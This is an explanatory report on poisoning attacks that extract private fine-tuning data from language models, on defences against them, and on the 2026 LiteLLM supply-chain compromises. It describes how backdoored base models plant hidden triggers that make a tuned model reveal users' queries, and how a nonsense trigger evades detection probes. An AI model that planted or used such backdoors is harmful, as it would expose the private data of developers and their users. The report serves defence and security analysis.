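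Adding more benign data did not weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned records and between 2,500 and 10,000 benign ones, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced between 6.48% and 7.51% of the OpenMathInstruct-2 questions. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. Using ten times as many queries raised the figure for Qwen2.5-7B from 6.48% to 19.31%, or about 970 questions.

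Furukawa and Oprea also tested a weaker attacker who can only chat with a hosted assistant whose provider later trains on its conversations. The assistant writes the questions and answers, so the attacker controls only the requests. For Qwen2.5-14B on OpenMathInstruct-2, this attack raised extraction to 3.49%, compared with 8.44% when the attacker submitted the same number of records directly. The directly submitted questions came from the same dataset as everyone else's, which a real attacker might struggle to match.

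### How closely the copies matched

The researchers counted matches using Levenshtein similarity, which is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another and equals 1 when the texts are identical. They counted a reply as near-verbatim if its similarity to a training question was above 0.80 for OpenMathInstruct-2 or 0.75 for AceReason. They chose these thresholds by inspecting examples and used the same ones with and without poison, so the comparison is fair even if the exact percentages depend on the cut-off.

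A near-verbatim match can still have wrong details. In one example from the paper, the model reproduced a long programming exercise with a similarity of 0.86, but changed a search word and a numerical limit. The exercise is still exposed, but a similar error in a phone number would make the number useless. The experiment does not show how well the attack would recover personal details, since all the records were mathematics and coding problems.

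The attacker also lacks the list of real questions that the researchers used to find matches, and so would have to pick a few hundred genuine questions out of tens of thousands of replies, many of them invented. This matters less to someone who only wants material for training a rival model, but poisoning improved that material only slightly. In a test on OpenMathInstruct-2, a model trained on questions extracted with poisoning scored 31.0 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 30.3 for a model trained on questions extracted without it.

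On Finance Alpaca, a dataset of short general and financial questions, poisoning increased extraction from Llama and Mistral-Nemo but reduced it from 2.04% to 1.24% for Qwen2.5-14B. Its questions average 12 tokens, compared with 64 in OpenMathInstruct-2, and the models could already produce similar ones before fine-tuning, so matches are weaker evidence of memorisation.

### Training only on the answers

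The main experiments computed the loss on both questions and answers, so training directly pushed the model to reproduce users' questions. Developers can compute it on the answers alone, and the model then uses the questions as context without learning to predict them. Furukawa and Oprea repeated four settings this way, with 100 poisoned records:

| Model and dataset | Loss on questions and answers: no poison → poison | Loss on answers only: no poison → poison |
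|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct-2 | 1.84% → 6.48% | 1.19% → 1.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct-2 | 2.31% → 2.77% | 0.93% → 1.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 1.19% → 1.28% | 0.61% → 0.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 1.90% → 6.07% | 0.61% → 0.77% |

This removed most of the near-verbatim leakage. Some risk remained under a looser measure that counts replies with the same meaning. Poisoning increased that rate in all four settings, including from 1.88% to 2.89% for Llama on AceReason. Training on answers alone is the easiest defence in the study to apply, but it protects only the questions, because the model still learns to predict any private information in the answers.

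### Why filters missed the poison

The researchers tested four filters on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign records. The best was CVDD, an anomaly detector that examined only the answers. It caught 38.8% of the poisoned records, and 36.9% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. The researchers had set CVDD to flag 2% of the data, about the true share of poison, which a real defender would not know.

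Anomaly detectors look for records that differ from the rest, but the attacker's records contain sensible mathematics in normal language, and some are ordinary questions with ordinary answers. Another filter used a language model told to reject records that did not help with solving mathematical or coding problems. In principle, this should have caught requests to write a question, but its F1 score was 0.024. None of the filters checked whether the answer in one record was the question in another, which is the link that makes the attack work.

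### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. If two training sets differ by one record, the probability of any given result can differ between them by at most a factor of *e*^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps each record's effect on every weight update (clipping) and then adds random noise. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

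The guarantee holds whatever the other records contain, including poison. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expected it to stop their attack, which depends on giving one record an outsized influence. They instead tested a simpler defense, capping each record's loss. A moderate cap greatly weakened the targeted attack but left ordinary membership inference effective. A much tighter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but poisoning could still triple its success. The tighter cap also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

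Noor and colleagues tested full differential privacy on four language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using 800 email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between one and 50 times in the training data. With ε set to 5, they made 9,600 extraction attempts across three training runs per model, and none succeeded. Clipping without noise was unreliable, and on Llama-3.2-1B it allowed them to recover every value that appeared 50 times.

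The protection reduced accuracy sharply. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 78.8% to 47.4% and Gemma-2-2B from 86.5% to 73.8%. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) describes the loss as especially severe for large models and proposes fine-tuning only selected parts of the model to reduce it. The formal guarantee at ε = 5 is also loose, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of *e*^5, or about 148. The evidence that ε = 5 is enough comes mainly from failed attacks, and Noor and colleagues' data contained no poisoned examples.

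Al Mamun and colleagues say that their attack can get around differential privacy. Poisoned models trained with DP-SGD never output the secret, so the researchers ranked candidate numbers by how sharply the loss rose around each one. The true number came first only when the noise was so low that ε was infinite, meaning there was no formal privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it was somewhere in the top 100, with a score below the average for the decoys. The experiment used one secret and a small GPT-2 model, whose performance was already poor at ε = 10. It shows that a minimal amount of noise is not enough to protect the secret, but not that the attack defeats a meaningful privacy guarantee.

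Developers also have to decide whether the guarantee covers each record or each user. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that limiting each record's influence can fail to protect someone who contributed many records. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies the stricter alternative, which gives every user the same protection however much they contribute.

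### Deduplication and limits on contributors

Removing duplicates is a precaution against memorisation, which repetition strengthens, but exact matching misses copies with small changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) put ten copies of 100-token passages into a model's fine-tuning data and measured memorisation by membership inference, where 0.5 is chance. Identical copies scored 0.90, copies with four tokens changed in each scored 0.87, and a single copy scored 0.59. Removing names and other personal details is also an incomplete defence, because attackers can often reconstruct them from the surrounding text (*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, 2026).

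Deduplication can itself leak whether a record is in the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) describes an attacker who submits a near-copy of a record they suspect is in the dataset. If the filter deletes the near-copy, the finished model behaves as though it hadn't been trained on it, which reveals that the victim's record was there. Deduplicating before training can also invalidate a differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee depends on one person's record being added without changing the others, but adding a record can cause the filter to delete others.

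Capping the number of records per person limits how much the model learns about any one contributor. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* reports on an attack that detects whether a user's data was used in training. Reducing each user's share from 100 documents to five lowered the attack's score from 77% almost to chance. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) suggests using the median number of records per user as the starting cap. A cap discards data from the most active contributors, so it suits services with many users and plenty of data.

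A cap also limits how many poisoned records one account can supply. Furukawa and Oprea used at least 50, so a limit of five would stop a single account from supplying enough to match their attack, but someone with ten accounts could still do it unless the company could tell that the accounts belonged to the same person.

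## Poisoned base models that leak the data used to fine-tune them

A supplier can poison a base model so that fine-tuning stores the customer's records in a form that the supplier can later retrieve. This can happen even if the customer downloads the model, fine-tunes it on its own machines, and never sends the records elsewhere. The supplier doesn't have to contribute any training data, unlike the malicious user in Furukawa and Oprea's study, who attacked a clean base model.

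The nearest conventional equivalent is a supplier who ships software with a hidden data collector. In both cases the customer installs the product willingly, and one tampered release can reach many customers. But a data collector has to send what it gathers back to the attacker, so a company may be able to stop or detect it by blocking or monitoring outgoing connections. A poisoned base model doesn't need to make any network connection. Training on a computer with no internet access doesn't prevent the leak, because the victim's own training run writes the private data into the weights, and the data gets out when the victim publishes the tuned model or lets outsiders use it.

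A poisoned model is also less useful to an attacker than a data collector in two ways. The attacker gets nothing without access to the tuned model. Even with access, the attacker can't rely on the output as they could on a collector's exact copies, because the model reproduces some training records, garbles others and outputs some that were never in the training data.

### Weights that trap individual records

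In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights of published models so that fine-tuning would leave traces of individual records. Each unit in a simple neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is above zero. When a record brings the total above zero, training changes the unit's weights in proportion to its inputs. If only one record does this, someone who compares the unit's weights before and after training can work out what the record contained.

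Researchers had already used this technique against federated learning, where the attacker sees each update as it happens. An attacker who supplies a base model sees only the finished model, after thousands of updates that would normally obscure any captured record. Feng and Tramèr therefore prepared units, which they called data traps, that respond to very few records and switch off after capturing one. Later training doesn't change the weights of a switched-off unit, so the record stays in them.

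A trap failed if two records activated it in the same training step, because the attacker then recovered a mixture of both. It also failed if the model happened to classify the captured record correctly, because the trap then stayed open and later records corrupted the captured data. In larger models, open traps could also ruin the model's ordinary performance. The paper reports only runs in which this did not happen, on the grounds that a victim whose fine-tuning failed would try again with other settings.

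The experiments used a small image classifier and two pretrained models, ViT for images and BERT for text. The attack recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples, including recognisable greyscale pictures and nearly perfect copies of short questions. The traps took up space that the models had used for normal work, which lowered accuracy. The poisoned ViT still reached 83% accuracy on a set of everyday pictures, and the poisoned BERT reached 78% on a question-sorting task.

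These results required the attacker to read the fine-tuned model's weights and the victim to retrain all of those weights for a classification task. An attacker who could only query the model could still tell with certainty whether a chosen record was in the fine-tuning data. Such an attacker could recover whole records only from the small image classifier. This took fewer than 10,000 queries and required feeding in arbitrary numbers, which a chat service does not allow.

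Other researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) applied weight-based traps to federated fine-tuning of four language models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and recovered text that closely matched the meaning of 59% to 79% of the samples. The attack also worked with LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter and leaves the base model's weights fixed. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), working at the same time as Feng and Tramèr, wrote another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*. Their aim was membership inference, which is more modest and needs only queries to the tuned model.

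### Recovering private queries through a chat interface

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a supplier could recover a victim's queries, meaning the user's side of each training example, from a modern language model just by sending it ordinary chat messages. A company may have spent heavily collecting realistic queries, and anyone who obtains them can generate new answers with another model.

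The supplier first trains the model on its own collection of queries and answers, mixed with examples of a hidden instruction. The instruction includes an opening word, and the model learns to respond with an exact copy of a query from the collection that begins with that word, or with a refusal if there is none. The victim then fine-tunes the model on private data. The model learns the victim's queries, and now outputs those instead of the supplier's when given the hidden instruction. The attacker can therefore obtain text they have never seen, unlike with most backdoors, which produce an output the attacker chose in advance.

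The team tested four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. The victim's data was 5,000 examples from either Dolly, a set of general instructions, or Finance, which adds financial questions. None of the Dolly queries and only 0.28% of the Finance queries appeared in the supplier's data, so the model could not simply have been repeating that data.

In the most successful realistic test, the attack recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 private queries word for word. The attacker did not know how the queries began and tried common opening words from public datasets. With Qwen2.5-32B, the figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew every opening word. That attacker also knew how many queries began with each word and collected about a million replies, so 94.9% is closer to an upper limit than to what a real attack would likely recover.

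The realistic test slightly favoured the attacker, because Dolly was one of the three public datasets that supplied the opening words. The 50 most common opening words from those datasets covered 88.5% of the Dolly queries. The 30 most common from the other two datasets covered 63.6% of the Dolly queries and 44.3% of the Finance queries. But the attack does not depend on guessing the opening words well, since a version that used none recovered 41.3% of the Dolly queries from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 39.6% for the standard version. Without opening words, however, the attacker could not steer the attack towards particular kinds of query.

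### Comparison with unpoisoned models

Some leakage would happen without any poisoning, since a fine-tuned model memorises part of its training data. Zhang and colleagues sent the same hidden instruction to models that had the same fine-tuning but no backdoor. On Qwen2.5-7B and Dolly, this recovered 9.1% of the queries, compared with 39.6% from the poisoned model. Another table gives 5.0% for what appears to be the same baseline. For the 76.3% result, the paper shows the baseline only in a chart, where the unpoisoned models leaked substantially less.

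The paper gives fuller baselines for a different measure, the match ratio. This counts how much of a reply agrees with a real query from the first word onwards, and equals 100% when the two are identical. These are the averages over ten replies for each opening word, when the attacker knew the word was in use:

| Model | Dolly, no backdoor | Dolly, backdoor | Finance, no backdoor | Finance, backdoor |
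|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6% | 25.3% | 8.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.4% | 43.3% | 19.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4% | 29.8% | 18.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.7% | 49.2% | 23.7% | 47.6% |

In every case, the backdoor roughly doubled or tripled how closely the replies matched the fine-tuning data, and within each family the larger model leaked more. But on average, less than half of a reply was correct. An attacker without the original dataset would have to work out which replies were genuine training data, though replies that recur are more likely to be.

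A third dataset, MATH, contains mathematics problems and was meant to show that the attack works when the victim's data looks nothing like the supplier's. All 16 figures in the table of MATH results are identical to the Finance figures for the same two models, which suggests a copying error. The attack probably does work on such data, because a separate MATH experiment, reported with the defences, gives an average match of 50.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

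Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor. Poisoned and unpoisoned versions of Qwen2.5-7B both scored 71.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the poisoned version was slightly better at following instructions. The backdoor also kept working when the victim fine-tuned with LoRA or compressed the finished model. The supplier can plant a second backdoor that makes the model give a fixed reply to a meaningless phrase, then use that phrase to check whether a victim that does not disclose its base model used the poisoned one. In tests, this reply appeared 99% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 81% in Llama-3.1-8B.

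### Why computing loss on queries matters

Like Furukawa and Oprea's attack, this one depends on the developer computing the loss on users' queries as well as on the answers, which stores the queries in the weights. An outsider normally has trouble extracting them, because the model learned them as text in the user's turn and a chat service shows only what the model writes in its own turn. The backdoor's hidden instruction makes the model write in its own turn what it learned as users' queries.

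An attacker can retrieve much less if the developer masks the queries, computing the loss on the answers alone. In the one setting that Zhang and colleagues tested, masking cut the average match from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for an unpoisoned model trained without masking.

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that several open-source training libraries, including TRL from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, computed loss on queries by default. According to TRL's current documentation, *SFT Trainer*, the default is now safer for data stored as separate prompts and completions, because the loss covers only the completions. For data stored as chat conversations, the loss still covers the whole conversation unless the developer selects an option that limits it to the assistant's replies.

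Masking the queries does not protect the answers. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on banking enquiries with the queries masked and made-up four-digit codes in some of the answers. When a code also appeared in the query, the model learned to copy it and barely memorised it, even after 64 repetitions. When the code appeared only in the answer, 16 repetitions were typically enough for the model to rank it first among all 10,000 possible codes. None of these models had a backdoor. The result suggests that a company which masks its queries should worry most about answers containing private details that are not in the query, such as an account number that an employee looked up.

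Masked text still influences training, because the model uses it to predict the answer. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines this risk for personal details that appear only in a model's inputs, such as names in health records. The paper assumes an attacker who already knows the text before the detail and tries to get the model to continue it with the detail.

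### Other defences and their costs

Zhang and colleagues tested several other defences. The table compares the average match ratio with and without those for which the paper reports it:

| Defence | Model and data | Match without → with defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking queries | Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 29.8% → 5.2% | Not measured |
| Differential privacy | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 50.9% → 0.9–1.3% | Maths accuracy fell from 14.0% to 1.2–4.6%; training took about 1.5 times the time and memory |
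| Safety training | Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 29.8% → 33.9% | 1,000 extra training examples |
| Safety training | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 43.3% → 39.8% | 1,000 extra training examples |

The safety training taught the models to refuse harmful requests and made them much harder to misuse, but it had little effect on extraction because the hidden instruction does not look harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused somewhat more often, but an attacker could ask for more replies and discard the refusals.

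Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse instead of weakening the backdoor. The match between the extracted queries and the private ones rose over the first seven or eight passes through the data, as the model learned the queries more thoroughly, and then levelled off.

Differential privacy stopped the extraction at every strength tested, from ε = 4 to a very loose ε = 100, but removed most of the model's mathematical ability. The loose settings may not protect against other poisoned models. Feng and Tramèr built one to exploit differentially private training, and it leaked almost as much as the formal guarantee allows. They concluded that guarantees looser than about ε = 8 are unsafe when the base model's supplier is untrusted.

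The team also tried to detect the backdoor by asking the tuned model for its training queries, using different wording from the hidden instruction. This recovered 26.7% of the queries from a poisoned model and 4.6% from an unpoisoned one, a difference a careful developer could notice. But a supplier can avoid detection by using a meaningless phrase as the hidden instruction. The same probe then recovered only 6.2% of the queries, while the meaningless phrase recovered 35.9%. The probe can therefore flag some poisoned models, but a normal result is not evidence that a model is clean.

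### What a buyer can do

The first decision is where to get the model. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums of their models and that users insist on them. A checksum would expose an altered copy uploaded by someone else, but this defence is untested and does not help if the original supplier is the attacker.

Buyers also need to consider any program code that comes with the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that such code can capture secrets, including access keys and identity numbers, while the victim fine-tunes the model offline. Li and colleagues recommend refusing custom model code by default, as Hugging Face's trainer already does, but nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models they surveyed on Hugging Face's site required it.

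In the researchers' tests, four automated code scanners raised no alerts, and 30 code reviews by two AI models failed to identify the attack. The researchers think a person who traced the flow of data by hand might find it. Cutting off the network would not have helped, because the stolen secrets came out later through the tuned model's replies. The researchers did not evaluate stricter isolation of the code or monitoring of the model's internal activity during training. Differential privacy at ε = 4 blocked the theft, but on tasks that depended on fine-tuning, it removed more than half of the improvement, and malicious model code could switch the protection off.

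Removing passwords, keys and personal identifiers before training limits what any of these attacks can steal, but it is hard to remove them all. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in which Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations that OpenAI had used for fine-tuning, despite filtering and human review.

Masking queries is the easiest defence with a measured benefit against a poisoned base model, though Zhang and colleagues tested it on only one model and one dataset and did not measure its effect on the tuned model's quality. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports that masking lowered a Llama model's average score from 39.4 to 38.7, and from 31.8 to 29.7 when the average excluded English and French. The effect may differ on other tasks, so developers should compare models tuned with and without masking on their own data.

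Finally, a buyer can restrict access to the tuned model. Keeping the weights private blocks the strongest version of Feng and Tramèr's attack, which requires reading them. Limiting who can use the model, and how much, should also hinder extraction by chat, because the realistic attack by Zhang and colleagues collected up to about 100,000 replies even with its shortest list of opening words. But they did not test such limits, and in a smaller experiment 15,000 replies were enough to recover 39.6% of the queries, so a limit would have to be well below 15,000.

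## The 2026 LiteLLM compromises and theft of credentials from AI developers

AI developers also depend on ordinary software written by other people, and a single malicious package can steal credentials from every machine that runs it. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI models. Both attacks stole credentials on a large scale, and thieves began trying the stolen credentials within hours. No model is known to have been poisoned as a result, although some of the credentials may have given the access needed to poison one.

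### Why LiteLLM sits close to valuable credentials

A company might use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside some that it runs itself. Each supplier has its own interface and issues its own access keys. LiteLLM puts all these models behind one interface and adds spending limits and logs. Programmers can use it as a library in their own software or run it as a gateway, a server that forwards requests from many applications. A gateway has to hold the keys for every supplier it forwards to, which is why Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, calls them the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog.

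Some of these gateways are easy to break into directly. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how the cloud security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. Microsoft (2026) reported intrusions in which attackers probably got in through an exposed gateway, then collected credentials, copied data from its database and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Attackers have to find and enter such gateways one at a time, whereas a malicious release of LiteLLM reaches everyone who installs it.

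### March 2026: a compromised security scanner

The first compromise began with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured automated workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole an access token. According to Akamai (2026), a group known as TeamPCP used the token on 19 March. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to packages on npm, the main public source of JavaScript code, then to tools from the security company Checkmarx, and finally to LiteLLM.

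LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline as a safety check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses that allowed attackers to get in through Trivy. The pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, so it automatically picked up the compromised one. Every step ran in a shared environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which the scanner could read although it didn't need them.

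On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers install packages, and soon after they uploaded version 1.82.8. They used the stolen credentials to upload both versions directly, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The source code on GitHub was unchanged, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

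The malicious versions searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to servers, and environment variables, which are settings where programmers often store passwords. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address made to look like one of the company's own. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway. According to Assured Intelligence (2026), the second version could also run whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

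Accounts differ on how long the compromised packages were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Daniel Hnyk independently counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, a figure Willison (2026) passed on the next day in *LiteLLM Hack*. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it runs the site and published them after working through the incident with LiteLLM, though it does not explain the difference. The longer period is the safer one to use when checking for exposure. LiteLLM tells people to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the packages.

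These figures measure downloads rather than victims, and an automated pipeline can download the same package many times a day. They do show how common it was for users to accept new versions without checking them. PyPI compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not exclude the malicious versions. Some people would have installed LiteLLM through these packages without knowing it.

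In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK describes both numbers as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification, although SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) states the first as fact in its headline. CloudSEK gives the same caveat for the well-known companies it lists as potentially affected, including Nvidia and Samsung. The pipeline estimate is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads. Some pipelines could have used copies cached inside a company, but the gap is a reason to treat 430,000 as the number of pipelines that might have been exposed rather than the number that ran the malware.

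There is better evidence that the thieves used some of what they took. Wiz told Assured Intelligence that it had seen attackers test stolen credentials, explore victims' Amazon cloud accounts, misuse automated workflows on GitHub and take more data. In some cases, the exploration began within 24 hours of the theft. PyPI also describes attackers using stolen publishing tokens to put malware into other packages, which then steal more tokens. On 27 March, malicious versions of a package from the communications company Telnyx appeared on PyPI as part of the same campaign. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

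### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. By 1 April, it had become the first organisation to confirm a breach tied to the LiteLLM compromise, according to Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026). Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms, in a statement quoted in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

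The extortion group Lapsus$ separately claimed to have Mercor's data and posted samples, which appeared to include messages from the company's Slack workspace. Data Phoenix reported that Mercor's spokesperson would not say what data the intruders had reached or whether the LiteLLM incident was connected to the group's claims. Mercor itself confirmed the breach and its link to LiteLLM, but the link between LiteLLM and the data Lapsus$ posted is unconfirmed.

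It is also unclear whether the thieves obtained any training data. Fortune (2026) described reports that they had taken customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects, but called the reports unconfirmed. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) states as fact that training information was exposed, and also says that Meta stopped working with Mercor. However, it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage in the organisation's database of AI incidents, so it adds little evidence for either claim.

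A supplier like Mercor is a possible route for poisoning because its work is used in post-training, where Banerjee and Aarne suspect vetting is looser. But to poison a customer's model, an intruder would have had to alter the data before Mercor delivered it, and none of the reports says that anyone did.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but a mistake in an experimental project let another attacker in. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. On 27 May, someone committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository, exposing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

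On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The system held a GitHub token that let its agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, so the attacker gained control of every repository. It should have belonged to an account with narrow permissions. GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed two-factor authentication, and it did not require the attacker to pass it again.

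The attacker then ran workflows in internal repositories to collect any credentials the workflows could access. This gave the attacker two engineers' tokens and access to several other internal systems, where the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI models.

With several identities, the attacker could make malicious changes look like routine work reviewed by colleagues. Strict approval rules blocked this in the repository that handles releases. The attacker used the owner's token to switch those rules off, and redirected the release process to fetch its code from a malicious repository.

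A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, allowing any engineer to start a release and any other to approve it. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the original requirement anyway, though this would have left more conspicuous entries in the logs.

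LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0 and published it at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped distributing it by 13:23. The company took until 14:20 to remove the infected container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the gateway, because it had to wake the people with access. The official image had been safe in March because it used fixed versions of its components, but in October several of the labels used to fetch images, including those for the latest and stable versions, pointed to infected copies.

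The package was available on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads. As with 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever Python started. According to Cornelißen, the stolen data included credentials for cloud services and build pipelines, tokens for AI programming tools, passwords saved in browsers, and the model suppliers' keys stored in the gateway's database. On a cloud server, the malware also requested the credentials that the cloud provider issues to the server. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a further function that loaded code from a remote source, which allowed the attacker to do more than steal credentials.

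Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models through a stolen account and leave its owner with the bill. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the October release, and the attacker remained unidentified.

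### Which stolen credentials could change a model

The attacker's behaviour in October points to theft of paid access to models. It does not settle what the stolen credentials would have allowed, which depends on the permissions each victim had attached to them. The published lists give only the types of credential. These are the permissions that such credentials usually carry:

| Credential | What it usually allows | Could its holder change datasets or weights? |
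|---|---|---|
| Key for calling a supplier's model | Sending requests at the victim's expense | No, unless the key also covers fine-tuning |
| Cloud credential that can only read storage | Copying datasets and weights | No |
| Cloud credential that can write to storage | Replacing or deleting stored files | Yes, if those files include datasets or weights |
| Database password | Reading records, and often editing them | Only if the database holds training records and the account can edit them |
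| GitHub token with write access | Changing code and automated workflows | Indirectly, through code that prepares data or trains models |
| Token for publishing packages or models | Releasing files in the victim's name | It changes what users download, but not the victim's internal copies |
| Key for logging in to a server | Acting as one of the server's users | Only if that user can edit the relevant files |

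Calling a model does not alter its weights, so the keys that the October attacker seems to have wanted most were among the least useful for poisoning. Someone who steals one can still run up large bills, and may be able to read stored files or past conversations if the provider makes them available through the same key.

A cloud server's credentials are more of a concern if the server trains models. It has to read its dataset and save checkpoints, so its credentials often allow both. If LiteLLM 1.107.0 ran on such a server, an intruder might have copied the data or overwritten the checkpoints. No evidence has emerged from either incident that this happened.

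### What would have stopped each attack

LiteLLM could have prevented its March compromise by fixing any one of the three weaknesses that Dholakia and Jaff identified. A pinned, previously checked version of Trivy would not have contained the malware. If the scan had run in a separate environment, the malware would not have had access to the publishing credentials. The company has since separated testing, scanning and publishing.

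LiteLLM also replaced its long-lived publishing credentials with Trusted Publishing. A project registers its build pipeline with PyPI, which gives the pipeline a token that soon expires, so a stolen token is useful only briefly. Trusted Publishing can also attach a signed statement of which pipeline produced a release. If LiteLLM had used these statements before March, a careful user could have noticed that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 did not come from the project's pipeline.

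The same check would not have exposed the October release, because it came from the right pipeline. Trusted Publishing can confirm where a package came from, but not whether someone has taken over the pipeline or whether the code is safe. LiteLLM has since changed how it signs container images. It first replaced the signing key and then, in November, stopped using a stored key, which an attacker could have stolen. An attacker who controlled the pipeline could presumably still get a malicious image signed.

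Cancelling the master key in May would have prevented the October attack. A token limited to the repositories the agents worked on would have confined the damage. The approval rules blocked the attacker's first attempt to change the release process, but anyone using the owner's account could switch them off. Such rules protect against the theft of an owner's token only if removing them requires a second person or a physical device.

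Users could protect themselves without relying on LiteLLM. A lock file records the exact version of each package a project uses and a checksum of its contents, much like the image hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended for datasets. A project with a lock file would have escaped both attacks unless someone updated the file while a malicious version was available. Users can get similar protection for container images by requesting them by checksum, since a label such as "latest" can be moved to a different image.

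PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any package version published in the last few days. Even a one-day cooldown would have kept out all three malicious versions, because each was removed within hours. A cooldown relies on someone else finding the malware first. It can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that identifies those fixes and lets them through.

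Another protection is to install fewer packages. On 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign that had put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the two on PyPI was the official Python package of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests to Mistral's models directly and does not install that package.

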